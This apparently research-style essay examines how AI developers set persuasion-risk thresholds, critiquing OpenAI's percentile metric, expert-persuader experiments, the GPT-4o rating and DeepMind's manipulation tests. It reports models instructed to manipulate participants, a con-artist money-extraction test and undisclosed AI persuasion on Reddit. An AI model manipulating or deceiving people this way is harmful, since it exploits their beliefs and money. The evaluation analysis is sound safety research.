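OpenAI's summary of its persuasion results is hard to reconcile with the scores. It says that o3-mini's arguments are "similarly persuasive" to human writing on the same topics and that the model doesn't outperform top human writers. But a random AI reply got a higher grade than a random human reply 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and if the two were similarly persuasive, that figure would be about 50 per cent. For comparison, a random man is taller than a random woman about 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI also reports no separate comparison with top writers. The summary resembles the definition of the Medium level, which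 refers to typical human-written content, so OpenAI may have been explaining the level it assigned to the model more than the result of this test.

The test's role in OpenAI's safety commitments ended in April 2025, when the company moved persuasion out of its framework.

### A probability reported as a percentile

OpenAI defined its percentile as the chance that evaluators rate a randomly chosen AI response above a randomly chosen human one. Statisticians call this the *probability of superiority*. A percentile rank is instead the share of a group that one performance exceeds.

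We can see the difference by assuming that the grades for human and AI responses both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. We set the human average at 0, use the standard deviation as our unit, and call the AI's average d. The share of human responses graded below the average AI response is then Φ(d), with Φ as in the election example, and this share is the average AI response's percentile rank.

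The probability of superiority is lower than this if the AI is ahead, because a random AI response may be one of the AI's worse ones. To calculate it, we subtract the human grade from the AI grade. The difference has an average of d, and its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of the two grades (their squared standard deviations) add up to 2. The AI response wins when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(d/√2). *Rank-based estimators of global treatment effects for cluster randomized trials* (2024) gives the same formula.

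| AI's average advantage (d) | Probability of superiority | Percentile rank of the average AI response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.19 | 80% | 88% |
| 1.64 | 88% | 95% |
| 1.81 | 90% | 96.5% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 99% |

A cutoff at "95" can therefore mean an advantage of 1.64 or 2.33. A model with an advantage of 2 would be at about the 98th percentile but would score only 92 per cent on OpenAI's measure, so the same grades would put it above one version of the cutoff and below the other.

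On these assumptions, OpenAI's scores of 80 to 90 per cent correspond to percentile ranks of 88 to 96.5. Some of its models may have passed the 95th percentile in the ordinary sense when the company reported that they were below it. The models were also much further ahead of the human replies than "similarly" suggests. A score of 80 per cent requires an advantage of 1.19 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an advantage of 0.8 large, and *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) compares it to the difference in height between girls of 13 and 18.

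The measure was ambiguous rather than vague, because OpenAI defined it but also invited readers to interpret the number as a percentile. A board member or journalist who saw only "90th percentile" would have underestimated the models.

### Ties, ceilings and disagreeing raters

Grades from 1 to 5 fit these bell curves only roughly. With so few grades, many comparisons end in a tie. Suppose half of the AI replies get a 5 and half get a 4, while half of the human replies get a 4 and half get a 3. The AI reply then wins 75 per cent of comparisons and ties the other 25 per cent. The AI scores 75 per cent if we count only wins, and 87.5 per cent if we count each tie as half a win, as *Success-Odds* (2020) does for data of this kind. OpenAI doesn't discuss ties, but its wording suggests that it counted only wins.

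The scale also stops at 5, which limits the percentile a model can reach. If a fifth of the human replies earned a 5, a model that always earned a 5 would win only 80 per cent of comparisons, or 90 per cent with ties counted as half-wins. No improvement in the model could take it past the 95th percentile. OpenAI has not published how many human replies earned a 5, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a model could have reached the superhuman range.

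Disagreement between raters also lowers the figure, because it adds to the spread of grades without making the AI any worse. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent when one person grades each reply, and half the variance in those grades comes from the raters' tastes. If OpenAI averaged many raters' grades for each reply, most of that variance would disappear, and the same replies would score between 96 and 97 per cent. A company could therefore end up above or below a threshold of 95 per cent by changing the number of raters.

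### Choosing the humans

The score also depends on which humans the model is compared with. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent against one group, which corresponds to an advantage of 2.33 standard deviations. Against a group one standard deviation more persuasive, the same model's advantage would be 1.33 standard deviations and its score about 83 per cent. It would drop from OpenAI's superhuman boundary to the lower part of the range that OpenAI reported for its models.

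OpenAI's baseline was selective, since it consisted of "persuasive" human replies. The company doesn't explain how it chose them, although deltas would be a natural criterion. Few replies earn a delta, so if OpenAI used that criterion, its baseline was much harder to beat than a random sample from the forum would have been. Anthropic's *Measuring Model Persuasiveness* instead used study participants, who wrote arguments of about 250 words and were promised a bonus for the most persuasive author. Scoring 90 per cent against them would mean something different from getting the same score against persuasive replies from a forum devoted to argument.

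One experiment on the same forum did report true percentile ranks for more than one reference group. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, describes how researchers used semi-automated accounts to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. They didn't tell the forum's users at the time that AI had written the comments. The outcome was whether the poster, the person being persuaded, awarded a delta. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

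A generic version of the AI received only the post. A personalised version also received the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model had inferred from the poster's history. The researchers trained a third version on comments that had earned deltas. For comparison, they calculated the success rate of every user who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. They counted users as experts if they had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year.

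| Version | Comments that earned a delta | Percentile among all these users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 17% | 98th | 96th |
| Trained on past deltas | 9% | 88th | 75th |

The choice of comparison group hardly affects the personalised version's percentile. But the version trained on past deltas would pass an 80th-percentile cutoff against all users and fail it against experts. The system also wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model picked the best, an advantage the forum's users presumably lacked.

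Researchers can define a reference group precisely, as this experiment did by requiring at least 30 comments and 30 deltas. But they still have to decide who belongs in it, and "expert persuader" also has borderline cases, since a user with 29 deltas is not a noticeably worse persuader than one with 30.

### What a rank leaves out

Only 3 per cent of human comments in the forum experiment earned a delta. The personalised AI earned one from 18 per cent of posters, which put it in the 99th percentile. When nearly everyone does badly at a task, a modest success rate is enough for a very high rank.

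A model's rank among human persuaders depends on how much those persuaders differ from one another, as well as on how persuasive the model is. Suppose human texts move readers' opinions by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A model whose texts have the same standard deviation would need to move opinions by about 2.5 points on average to reach a 95 per cent probability of superiority. If the standard deviation for both were 5 points, the model would need to move opinions by about 13.6 points. Both models would have the same score, although one has more than five times the effect of the other. A developer that wants to know how far a model moves opinions has to measure that directly, as Google DeepMind's studies with participants do.

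The percentile leaves out cost and reach, although OpenAI originally worried about persuasion because a model could produce it in quantity for almost nothing. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters earned a basic £30 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A million such conversations would cost £7 million in basic pay and take more than 230,000 hours. An AI only as good as the debaters would have a probability of superiority of 50 per cent, but whoever controlled it could hold those conversations simultaneously and for far less money. The same researchers point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each viewer. For mass persuasion, the percentile may therefore measure the less important of the two factors.

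A rank also applies only to the task that produced it. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. The tests included two that OpenAI had used alongside ChangeMyView. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a secret codeword without noticing. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

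Some of the disagreement came from refusals, mostly on tasks that involved manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, so a highly capable model could rank low because it refused. A low rank may therefore reflect a removable safeguard. Most of these tests used AI in place of human listeners, so the results may not carry over to people. Even so, they give a developer little reason to assume that a model would rank the same at fraud as in forum debates.

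Even a single test can give conflicting impressions of how persuasive a model is, depending on whether we count victims or losses. In MakeMePay, OpenAI found that a version of o3-mini without its usual safety training, playing a con artist, obtained a payment in 79 per cent of conversations but only 9 per cent of the money available.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues made a much more demanding comparison than the one with Reddit replies. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, spanning 18,978 conversations, AI models competed against persuaders with proven skill or long experience. The models included several versions of Claude and GPT, as well as Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

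The first three experiments covered ten British policy positions and measured opinions before and after a written conversation, as the *Science* experiments had. The software matched participants at random with a human or an AI, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject.

The researchers' first group of persuaders was 132 ordinary members of the survey platform Prolific, who represented the UK population. To find better persuaders, they had already held a four-round tournament on Prolific, in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The most persuasive advanced from each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

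The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, and every other group had to use the same ones. They had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

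Everyone except the ordinary members competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus rose with their effect relative to the AI's and averaged £8 to £10.

| Human persuaders | Basic pay per hour | Average shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
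| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation. Their average effect rose by about a point, which could be chance.

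The AI led on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

No individual human had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average. The researchers made 318 estimates for 275 people, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in those two experiments. They calculated that a new persuader from any of these groups had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of beating the AI's average effect, which puts the AI above the 99.9th percentile of persuaders.

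This rank sounds more dramatic than the lead of 4 to 8 points because persuaders within a group differed so little. For the debaters, the researchers assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points, based on all the groups together, so the 95th percentile would be only a little more than 1 point above the debaters' average. A very small improvement could push a model past a threshold set there, and its rank could barely rise after that.

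Individual conversations vary much more than persuaders' averages do, so the AI's probability of superiority would be much closer to 50 per cent for single conversations. If the shifts in opinion after AI and debater conversations both had a standard deviation of 20 points, an AI with a lead of 4.6 points would shift opinion more than a debater in only 56 per cent of randomly paired conversations. The AI could therefore be above the 99.9th percentile of persuaders but only slightly above 50 per cent on a measure like OpenAI's, which compares single responses.

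The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

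Most of these effects faded. By the follow-up survey months later, the human persuaders' average effect on opinions had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. A ranking based on the follow-up survey would still put the AI above the humans on opinions, even though most of its effect had gone.

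### Human comparisons after the experts

If a developer had promised to act once AI could out-persuade human experts in written conversation, these results would oblige it to act. It could not use the same percentile to decide what to do about later models unless it compared them with a stronger group of humans. A model that moved opinion by 14 points and one that moved it by 30 would both rank above practically every person in the experiments.

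A company could keep the human comparison without this ceiling by reporting multiples of the human effect. The AI moved opinions about 1.9 times as far as the canvassers did and raised about 3.2 times as much extra money. It would therefore fall just short of a threshold of "twice as persuasive as professionals" on opinions but exceed it on donations. Such a threshold would also not show whether the professionals' own effect was large enough to matter.

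Below the level of experts, comparing a model with human persuaders helps us estimate harm in a way that a number of points does not. Campaigns have employed canvassers for generations, so we know roughly what they can achieve. If a model matches them, a developer can ask what would happen if a campaign suddenly had a million canvassers who worked for almost nothing. Nobody has similar experience of persuaders who are far better than any human, so the comparison no longer helps us estimate harm at that level.

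A threshold would also have to specify the test conditions. When the AI was held to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it had no lead over the coached debaters, and it would rank near the middle of a group it had beaten completely without those limits. Equal speed is the fairer test of skill at choosing arguments, but a developer concerned about harm has more reason to test the model at the speed it will have in actual use.

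The experiments also don't show that any model has reached OpenAI's old High level, because these debaters and canvassers were anonymous strangers in a chat window, without a change agent's fame or allies. The chat format may also have put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't use their voices or faces, and the software prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer.

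People may be more persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport and standing could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that make a large difference less likely. In one, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. In the other, adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. Neither study compared a human with an AI that could speak. The experiments also leave out persuaders the listener already knows, such as a friend or a family doctor. At most £1 was at stake in the donation experiment, so an AI that outdid the canvassers there might not do so when someone is choosing a candidate or deciding whether to give a large sum.

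## In what sense a threshold is arbitrary

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model above the 95th percentile of human persuaders, and a critic calls the figure arbitrary. She may mean that 94 or 96 would have done just as well, or that nobody has shown that a model's percentile is closely related to the harm it could cause. Or she may suspect that the company chose 95 because it expects its next model to score 93. The company can accept the first objection and still keep its threshold, but it would find the threshold much harder to keep if the percentile turned out to be unrelated to harm.

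### Why 95 and not 94

Law is full of numbers that could have been slightly different. England lowered its age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970, and Japan lowered its from 20 to 18 in 2022. Nobody matures overnight on a birthday, and some 17-year-olds are more responsible than some 25-year-olds. Still, few people would conclude that a country should have no age of majority, or that 6 or 45 would be as good as 18. The age of majority exists to protect people who can't yet manage their own affairs, and this purpose rules out most ages but leaves a range within which lawmakers have to choose.

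Lawmakers could avoid choosing an exact threshold by writing a vague rule. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott (1997) argues that some vagueness in law is unavoidable. His later work, which Asgeirsson (2012) examines in detail in *Vagueness, legal content, and legal interpretation*, starts from the point that laws guide action for a purpose. When lawmakers can choose between a precise rule and a vague one, they therefore have to ask which would have worse consequences. An exact age of majority treats some mature teenagers as children. A standard such as "old enough to manage his affairs" would avoid this, but a bank clerk would then have to assess the maturity of every teenager who wanted a loan.

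Vague rules can work. Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* discusses a "reasonable speed" law that came before an Ohio court in 1917, and answers the objection that such laws leave drivers unsure whether they are complying. People near a vague line at least know that they are near it. *§ 5.02 Statutory Clarity* quotes the House of Lords' remark that people who skate on thin ice can't expect a sign at the exact spot where they will fall in.

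Once lawmakers have picked a number, people have a reason to follow it that they didn't have before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of Britain's 20 per cent value added tax. Parliament could have chosen 19 or 21, but it has the power to decide, and its decision binds taxpayers, tax officials and judges. If each official could second-guess the rate, no business would know what it owed. Similarly, a company should decide whether to set its threshold at 95 or 96 before it scores a model. If it chooses 95 and the model scores 95.3, the fact that it could have chosen 96 is a poor reason to ignore the threshold.

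Lawmakers want exact ages and speed limits largely because officials have to apply them quickly to millions of people. An AI developer releases only a handful of major models a year and can study each one for weeks, so an exact number saves it little effort. It still has a reason to want one, because the people who decide on a release will be under pressure to find the new model acceptable, and an exact number gives them less discretion.

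The fact that a threshold of 95 could have been 94 is therefore not a reason to reject it. But a company would be wrong to say that its model is safe because it scored 94, since that assumes that 95 marks a real difference.

### Whether human parity stands out

The economist Thomas Schelling gave another reason for choosing one point from a range. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have served just as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. He used the idea to explain limits in war. Two enemies may avoid poison gas altogether but would struggle to agree on a permitted amount, since either side could always ask why it shouldn't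 be slightly higher.

Developers would benefit from a focal point for persuasion, a threshold they could all settle on. If they did, none would gain by drawing a looser one, and employees and critics would notice when a company crossed it. Human parity, the point at which a model persuades as well as people do, is an obvious candidate. It might even be a natural cutoff, where the harm changes sharply.

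Campaigns care about cost as well as persuasiveness, so they would switch from hiring people to using a model well before the model persuaded as well as people do. This weakens the best argument for a natural cutoff, which is that campaigns would switch only at parity. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, professional canvassers earned £140 an hour and moved opinion by 6.9 points. A model that moved opinion half as far for £1.40 an hour would cost a fiftieth as much per point, assuming its conversations were equally long. Parity matters more when a model and a person argue opposite sides to the same listener, because above parity the model wins more often than it loses. Even then, the model's chance of winning rises only slightly as it passes parity, from 49 to 51 per cent.

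Parity with humans comes readily to mind, but it isn't much of a focal point either, because people who adopt it interpret it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, compared their models with different groups of writers. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and coached debaters by 9.7, so "as persuasive as a human" could mean either effect, and the second is about twice the first. Companies could turn parity into a focal point by all adopting one published test with one group of people.

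The number 95 stands out mainly because scientists often use 95 per cent confidence intervals. That convention makes the number easy to agree on, but it has nothing to do with persuasion.

### From a score to harm

A speed limit is easier to defend than a percentile because we know how speed is related to harm. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian hit by a car has an average risk of death of 10 per cent at 23 miles an hour, 25 per cent at 32 and 50 per cent at 42. The curve has no natural cutoff, but a town choosing between limits of 20 and 30 knows roughly how much more dangerous the higher limit is.

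Nobody can draw such a curve for a persuasion score like OpenAI's. The score measures how persuasive raters found a text, and several things have to happen before a highly rated text causes serious harm.

| Step | Why it may fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate a text highly would also change their minds | We can admire an argument without accepting it | AI judges did only slightly better than guessing when Chen and colleagues asked which forum replies had changed the poster's mind |
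| The change lasts | People forget, or hear the other side | In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months |
| People act on it | Agreeing in a survey costs nothing | The AI raised donations by 21p out of a possible £1, but had no detectable effect on a new donation months later |
| The actions add up to serious harm | The model may reach few people, rivals may cancel its effect, or the cause may be a good one | No experiment has measured this |

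Some invented figures show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a model changes the minds of 10 per cent of the people who talk with it, a fifth of those people still hold their new view on election day, and half of that fifth vote differently because of it. If 5 per cent of the electorate talks with the model, it changes 0.05 per cent of votes. But each of these four figures could easily be half or double our guess. If all four were half, the model would change 0.003 per cent of votes, which would almost never matter. If all four were double, it would change 0.8 per cent, and if those people switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would move by 1.6 points. A company that knows only how raters graded the model's text must also estimate how those grades relate to changed minds, so learning that the model scored 95 rather than 94 would barely alter its estimate of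 the harm.

Endicott draws a distinction that helps explain why age works better as a dividing line. As Asgeirsson describes it, several features may bear on whether someone is a child, but age stands out, and everyone can be ranked by it. "Neglect" and "reasonable" depend on many features that share no common unit. "Dangerously persuasive" is closer to "neglect", because it too leaves open which features count and how to weigh them. A percentile picks out one feature, and nobody has shown that this feature stands out as age does.

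This complaint is much more serious than the one about 94 and 95. If a company can't connect its score with harm, the score can't justify either holding a model back or calling it safe. But if a higher score makes harm even somewhat more likely, a sudden rise is still a good reason to pay for a study of whether people's opinions and behaviour change.

### The benchmark dose

Toxicologists often have to draw a line on a smooth curve too. As the dose of a chemical rises, more animals fall ill, and there may be no dose at which the illness suddenly starts. They traditionally looked for the highest tested dose at which they saw no statistically significant harm. That answer depended on which doses they tested, and a small experiment could make a chemical look safer because it was less likely to detect harm. In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed the *benchmark dose* method as an alternative.

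A toxicologist using this method gives several groups of animals different doses and fits a curve to the share in each group that develops some harm, such as liver damage. She then chooses a small response by convention, commonly an extra risk of 10 per cent, and finds the dose that causes it. If P(d) is the share of animals with liver damage at dose d,

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)).

Extra risk is the share of otherwise healthy animals that the dose makes ill. If 4 per cent of untreated rats have liver damage, an extra risk of 10 per cent means that 13.6 per cent of dosed rats have it (4 per cent, plus a tenth of the other 96). Suppose the curve reaches 13.6 per cent at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. This estimate is uncertain, so the toxicologist takes the lower end of its confidence interval, say 12 milligrams. Regulators then divide by a safety factor, often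 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. With a factor of 100, the daily limit for people is 0.12 milligrams per kilogram.

The toxicologist could have chosen 5 per cent, which would have roughly halved the benchmark dose. Her reason for preferring 10 is practical. Ordinary animal experiments can't reliably detect much smaller increases, and she would have to guess at the curve's shape below that. But she doesn't claim that harm begins at 10 per cent, and anyone who prefers 5 can redo the calculation.

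A developer could copy some of this by adopting the convention that it will act once a half-hour conversation with its model leads an extra 5 per cent of people to send money to a stranger. If asked why not 4 per cent, it could answer as the toxicologist does, that the number is an open convention on a scale of something harmful. It could also copy her treatment of uncertainty by acting whenever the *upper* end of its estimate reached 5 per cent, so that a small, imprecise study would make release harder. A company that instead waits for a statistically significant difference between its model and human persuaders repeats the old mistake in toxicology, because a smaller study is less likely to find one.

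The analogy with toxicology fails because persuasion has no comparable dose-response curve. Unlike liver damage in a rat, a change of mind can be good, as when a model persuades someone to see a doctor. The effect of persuasion also depends on competing messages, since a voter usually hears from both sides. And while toxicologists can raise the dose until the animals fall ill, developers can't test increasingly strong persuasion on real elections until one goes wrong.

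Toxicologists don't know the exact curve for people either, which is why they need a safety factor. But they have measured the harm itself in one species and have some experience of how much species differ. Nobody has comparable experience of how an effect on paid survey participants translates into harm to a country, so nobody can say whether the right safety factor is 2 or 200.

### GPT-4o's borderline rating

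For the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI tested how GPT-4o's text affected people's political opinions. Participants read articles by the model or talked with it, and OpenAI compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive than the human articles in aggregate, but it was in three of twelve instances. OpenAI concluded that text had "marginally" crossed from the Low level for persuasion into Medium, and rated the model's voice Low. It said it had registered its thresholds in advance, but the card's section on persuasion doesn't state them.

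The model could lose overall and still cross the Medium threshold, as it did, because OpenAI's framework defines Medium as persuasiveness *comparable* to typical human-written content. The comparison was also with professionals, who are presumably better than typical writers. The result therefore fits Medium if the AI came close behind them and Low if it was far behind, but OpenAI doesn't report the average for text, so readers can't tell which.

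How to combine the twelve comparisons also matters. Suppose professional articles moved opinion by 4 points on every topic, and the AI moved it 5 points in three comparisons and 3 points in the other nine. The AI's average would be 3.5 points, or 87.5 per cent of the human effect.

| Rule for reaching Medium | Rating |
|---|---|
| AI ahead on average | Low |
| AI ahead in at least half of the comparisons | Low |
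| AI ahead in at least a quarter of them | Medium |
| AI ahead in at least one | Medium |
| AI's average at least 90% of the human average | Low |
| AI's average at least 80% of the human average | Medium |

The model is the same in every row. Another problem with the rule that one win is enough is that the result depends on how many comparisons the company runs. A model with a one-in-four chance of coming out ahead in each comparison has a 44 per cent chance of at least one win in two independent comparisons, and a 97 per cent chance in twelve.

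OpenAI also does not explain what it means for the AI to "exceed" the human articles. If any lead counted, two equally persuasive sources would each tend to win about six of the twelve comparisons, and three wins would suggest that the AI was weaker. If only statistically significant leads counted, three wins would be impressive, because luck alone would produce three or more in twelve independent comparisons only about 0.3 per cent of the time, assuming a 2.5 per cent chance of a false win in each.

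The voice study raises the same problem. More than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races took part, and the study measured which party they preferred in a hypothetical vote. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. If three quarters of the human effect counts as comparable, only the clips reach Medium, and someone has to decide whether one format is enough. A week later, the effect was 0.8 per cent for the AI conversations and slightly negative for the clips, so a rule that counted only lasting changes would not have counted the clips as persuasive.

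OpenAI then took the highest rating twice. It rated text Medium and voice Low, so persuasion was Medium. It rated hacking, biological threats and autonomy Low, so the Medium for persuasion made the whole model Medium. In its framework, OpenAI said it responds to each risk category separately because capabilities don't all improve at the same rate, and that doing so errs on the side of safety. That is a good reason to take the highest rating across different dangers, since a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer if it is bad at persuasion. It is a weaker reason to take the best of twelve similar measurements, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck.

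We could choose between these rules by asking how someone would use the model to cause harm. A propagandist can pick the topics on which the model does best, so a few strong results may matter most, provided they hold up when the company repeats the test with new participants. For a chatbot that millions of people consult about everything, the average is more relevant. Either choice would be less arbitrary than one made without a reason, even if the exact cutoff remained a convention.

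The rating had little practical effect, because OpenAI allowed itself to release Medium models. An equally close result at the line between Medium and High would have decided whether the company could release the model. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay that uses the GPT-4o rating as its main case, points out that the evidence is much more conditional than the label. Someone who read only "Medium" would not know that the rating depended on how OpenAI combined its results.

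### Numbers chosen by the company they bind

OpenAI registered its thresholds before the study, which partly protects it from the suspicion that it chose them to fit the results. But outsiders can't check a threshold they haven't seen. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the 2023 framework but called it very vague in places, and warned that it depended on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming its metrics.

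A company's threshold differs most from a tax rate in who sets and applies it. Parliament sets the tax rate, and a business can't lower it in a bad year. A developer sets its own threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the model has crossed it. Waldron's *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* discusses a related difficulty, that people may apply words like "reasonable" and "excessive" differently from the officials who enforce the law. A court may disagree with a driver who considers his speed reasonable. But when a company considers its own model's effect less than substantial and the commitment is voluntary, there may be nobody with the power to overrule it.

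OpenAI changed its release rules in April 2025, in the same update that removed persuasion from its framework. The company had previously limited releases to models rated Medium risk or below. Fortune (2025) reported that it might now release even a model with a critical risk if a rival lab had already released a similar one. Safety experts disagreed about the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing its framework voluntarily. A reasonable argument for the exception is that a second dangerous model may add less harm than the first. But if every company follows this reasoning, a release by the least careful one allows all the others to release similarly dangerous models.

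A company may also have good reasons to move a threshold. OpenAI said from the start that its levels were speculative and would change with research. A developer that learned that persuasion fades within a week would be right to reconsider its threshold. A good reason is one the company would have accepted before it knew how its next model would score. When OpenAI raised its bar for "clear superhuman performance" in January 2025, no model benefited, because the scores were all below 95. If a model had just scored 96, the same change would have been hard to trust.

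A number that suits the company may still be the right one, and a disinterested committee might also have chosen 95. But outsiders who can't verify the number have to rely on how the company chose it. If they suspect the company chose it to suit itself, the threshold can't give them the assurance it was supposed to provide. A company that can raise its threshold whenever a model reaches it has promised very little, however good its original reasons were.

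### In defence of human comparisons

One reason to think a comparison with people is the best threshold we have is that it is easy to understand. A board member knows roughly what it means for a model to be as persuasive as a professional canvasser, while "6.9 points on a 100-point scale" means little to her. But the comparison can also mislead her, because she knows what one canvasser can do in an afternoon, and the danger comes from having a million of them. OpenAI's percentiles also sounded easy to understand, but they were not percentile ranks in the ordinary sense.

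Comparisons with humans are also measurable, as the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues demonstrate. This gives them an advantage over "severe harm", but not over a direct measure of changed opinions. To rank the AI among human persuaders, the researchers first had to measure how far each of them moved people's opinions. A company that runs such an experiment already has the direct measure, and it loses information if it reports only the rank. A test based on raters' grades skips this measurement, so it can't show whether high grades correspond to changed minds.

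The best defence of a threshold at the level of the best human persuaders is that we have no experience with anything more persuasive. Societies have developed advertising law, rules for elections and a habit of distrusting salesmen in response to human persuaders. On this view, a company has good reason to be more careful above the threshold because it can no longer learn from the past, whether or not the harm also changes at that point.

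This is a good reason to be cautious about models more persuasive than any human, but not a good reason to be confident about less persuasive ones. Our experience is with human persuaders, who can each talk to only a limited number of people. A model no more persuasive than the average person could hold a million private conversations in one evening, so the scale of persuasion could exceed anything we have experienced well before any model reaches the 95th percentile.

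## Thresholds based on changed beliefs and behaviour

A developer can also measure how its model affects people's beliefs and behaviour, without comparing it to human persuaders. To test for harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind has a model try to change participants' minds, then checks whether they will sign a petition, give up money or make an investment. These actions are closer to harm than raters' grades are.

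### From a rating to a petition

Akbulut and colleagues carried out the largest of these tests, using Gemini 3 Pro. Their experiments on public policy had five steps.

1. The participant rates their support for a policy from 0 to 100. One of the policies would let the police use live facial recognition in public places.
2. The researchers assign the participant at random either to chat with the model for at least five turns or to turn over six cards with short written arguments. The model and the cards both argue for one side.
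3. The participant rates the policy again.
4. The researchers offer the participant a petition that matches their final view, and then the chance to give some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group with the same aim.
5. The researchers explain the experiment and reveal that they invented the campaign group.

In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

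The researchers gave the model one of two sets of instructions. Under *explicit steering*, they gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, they gave it the goal without mentioning these techniques, and told it not to deceive the participant or make up information.

The researchers then used the ratings to classify each participant's belief as changed or unchanged. Participants who began on the other side counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who already agreed, or had no preference, counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counted, but a move from 5 to 45 did not. Among participants who already agreed, a move from 98 to 99 counted, but a move from 60 to 79 did not. These rules are precise, but they are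 conventions about what counts as a change of belief.

### Why an odds ratio needs a baseline

Google DeepMind reports its results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. The researchers take the odds that people who chatted with the model changed a belief, or gave a signature, and divide them by the same odds for people who read the cards. A ratio of 1 means the model and the cards did equally well.

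We can't tell from the odds ratio alone how many people the model affected. If a share p of the card group signs a petition and the odds ratio is R, the share of the AI group that signs is Rp / (1 − p + Rp). With a ratio of 2, the increase in the share who sign varies widely with p.

| Share who sign after reading the cards | Share who sign after talking with the model | Extra signatures per 100 people |
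|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

The same thing happened in the policy experiments. Under non-explicit steering, the odds ratio was 1.25 for both signing the petition and donating. But the share who signed rose from 33.6 to 38.8 per cent, about twice the increase in the share who donated, which rose from 12.1 to 14.6 per cent.

A promise to act at an odds ratio of 2 would therefore take effect at different amounts of influence in different tasks. A company could avoid this by setting its threshold in extra people persuaded per hundred, or by publishing the baseline share along with the ratio.

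### The Gemini 3 Pro assessment

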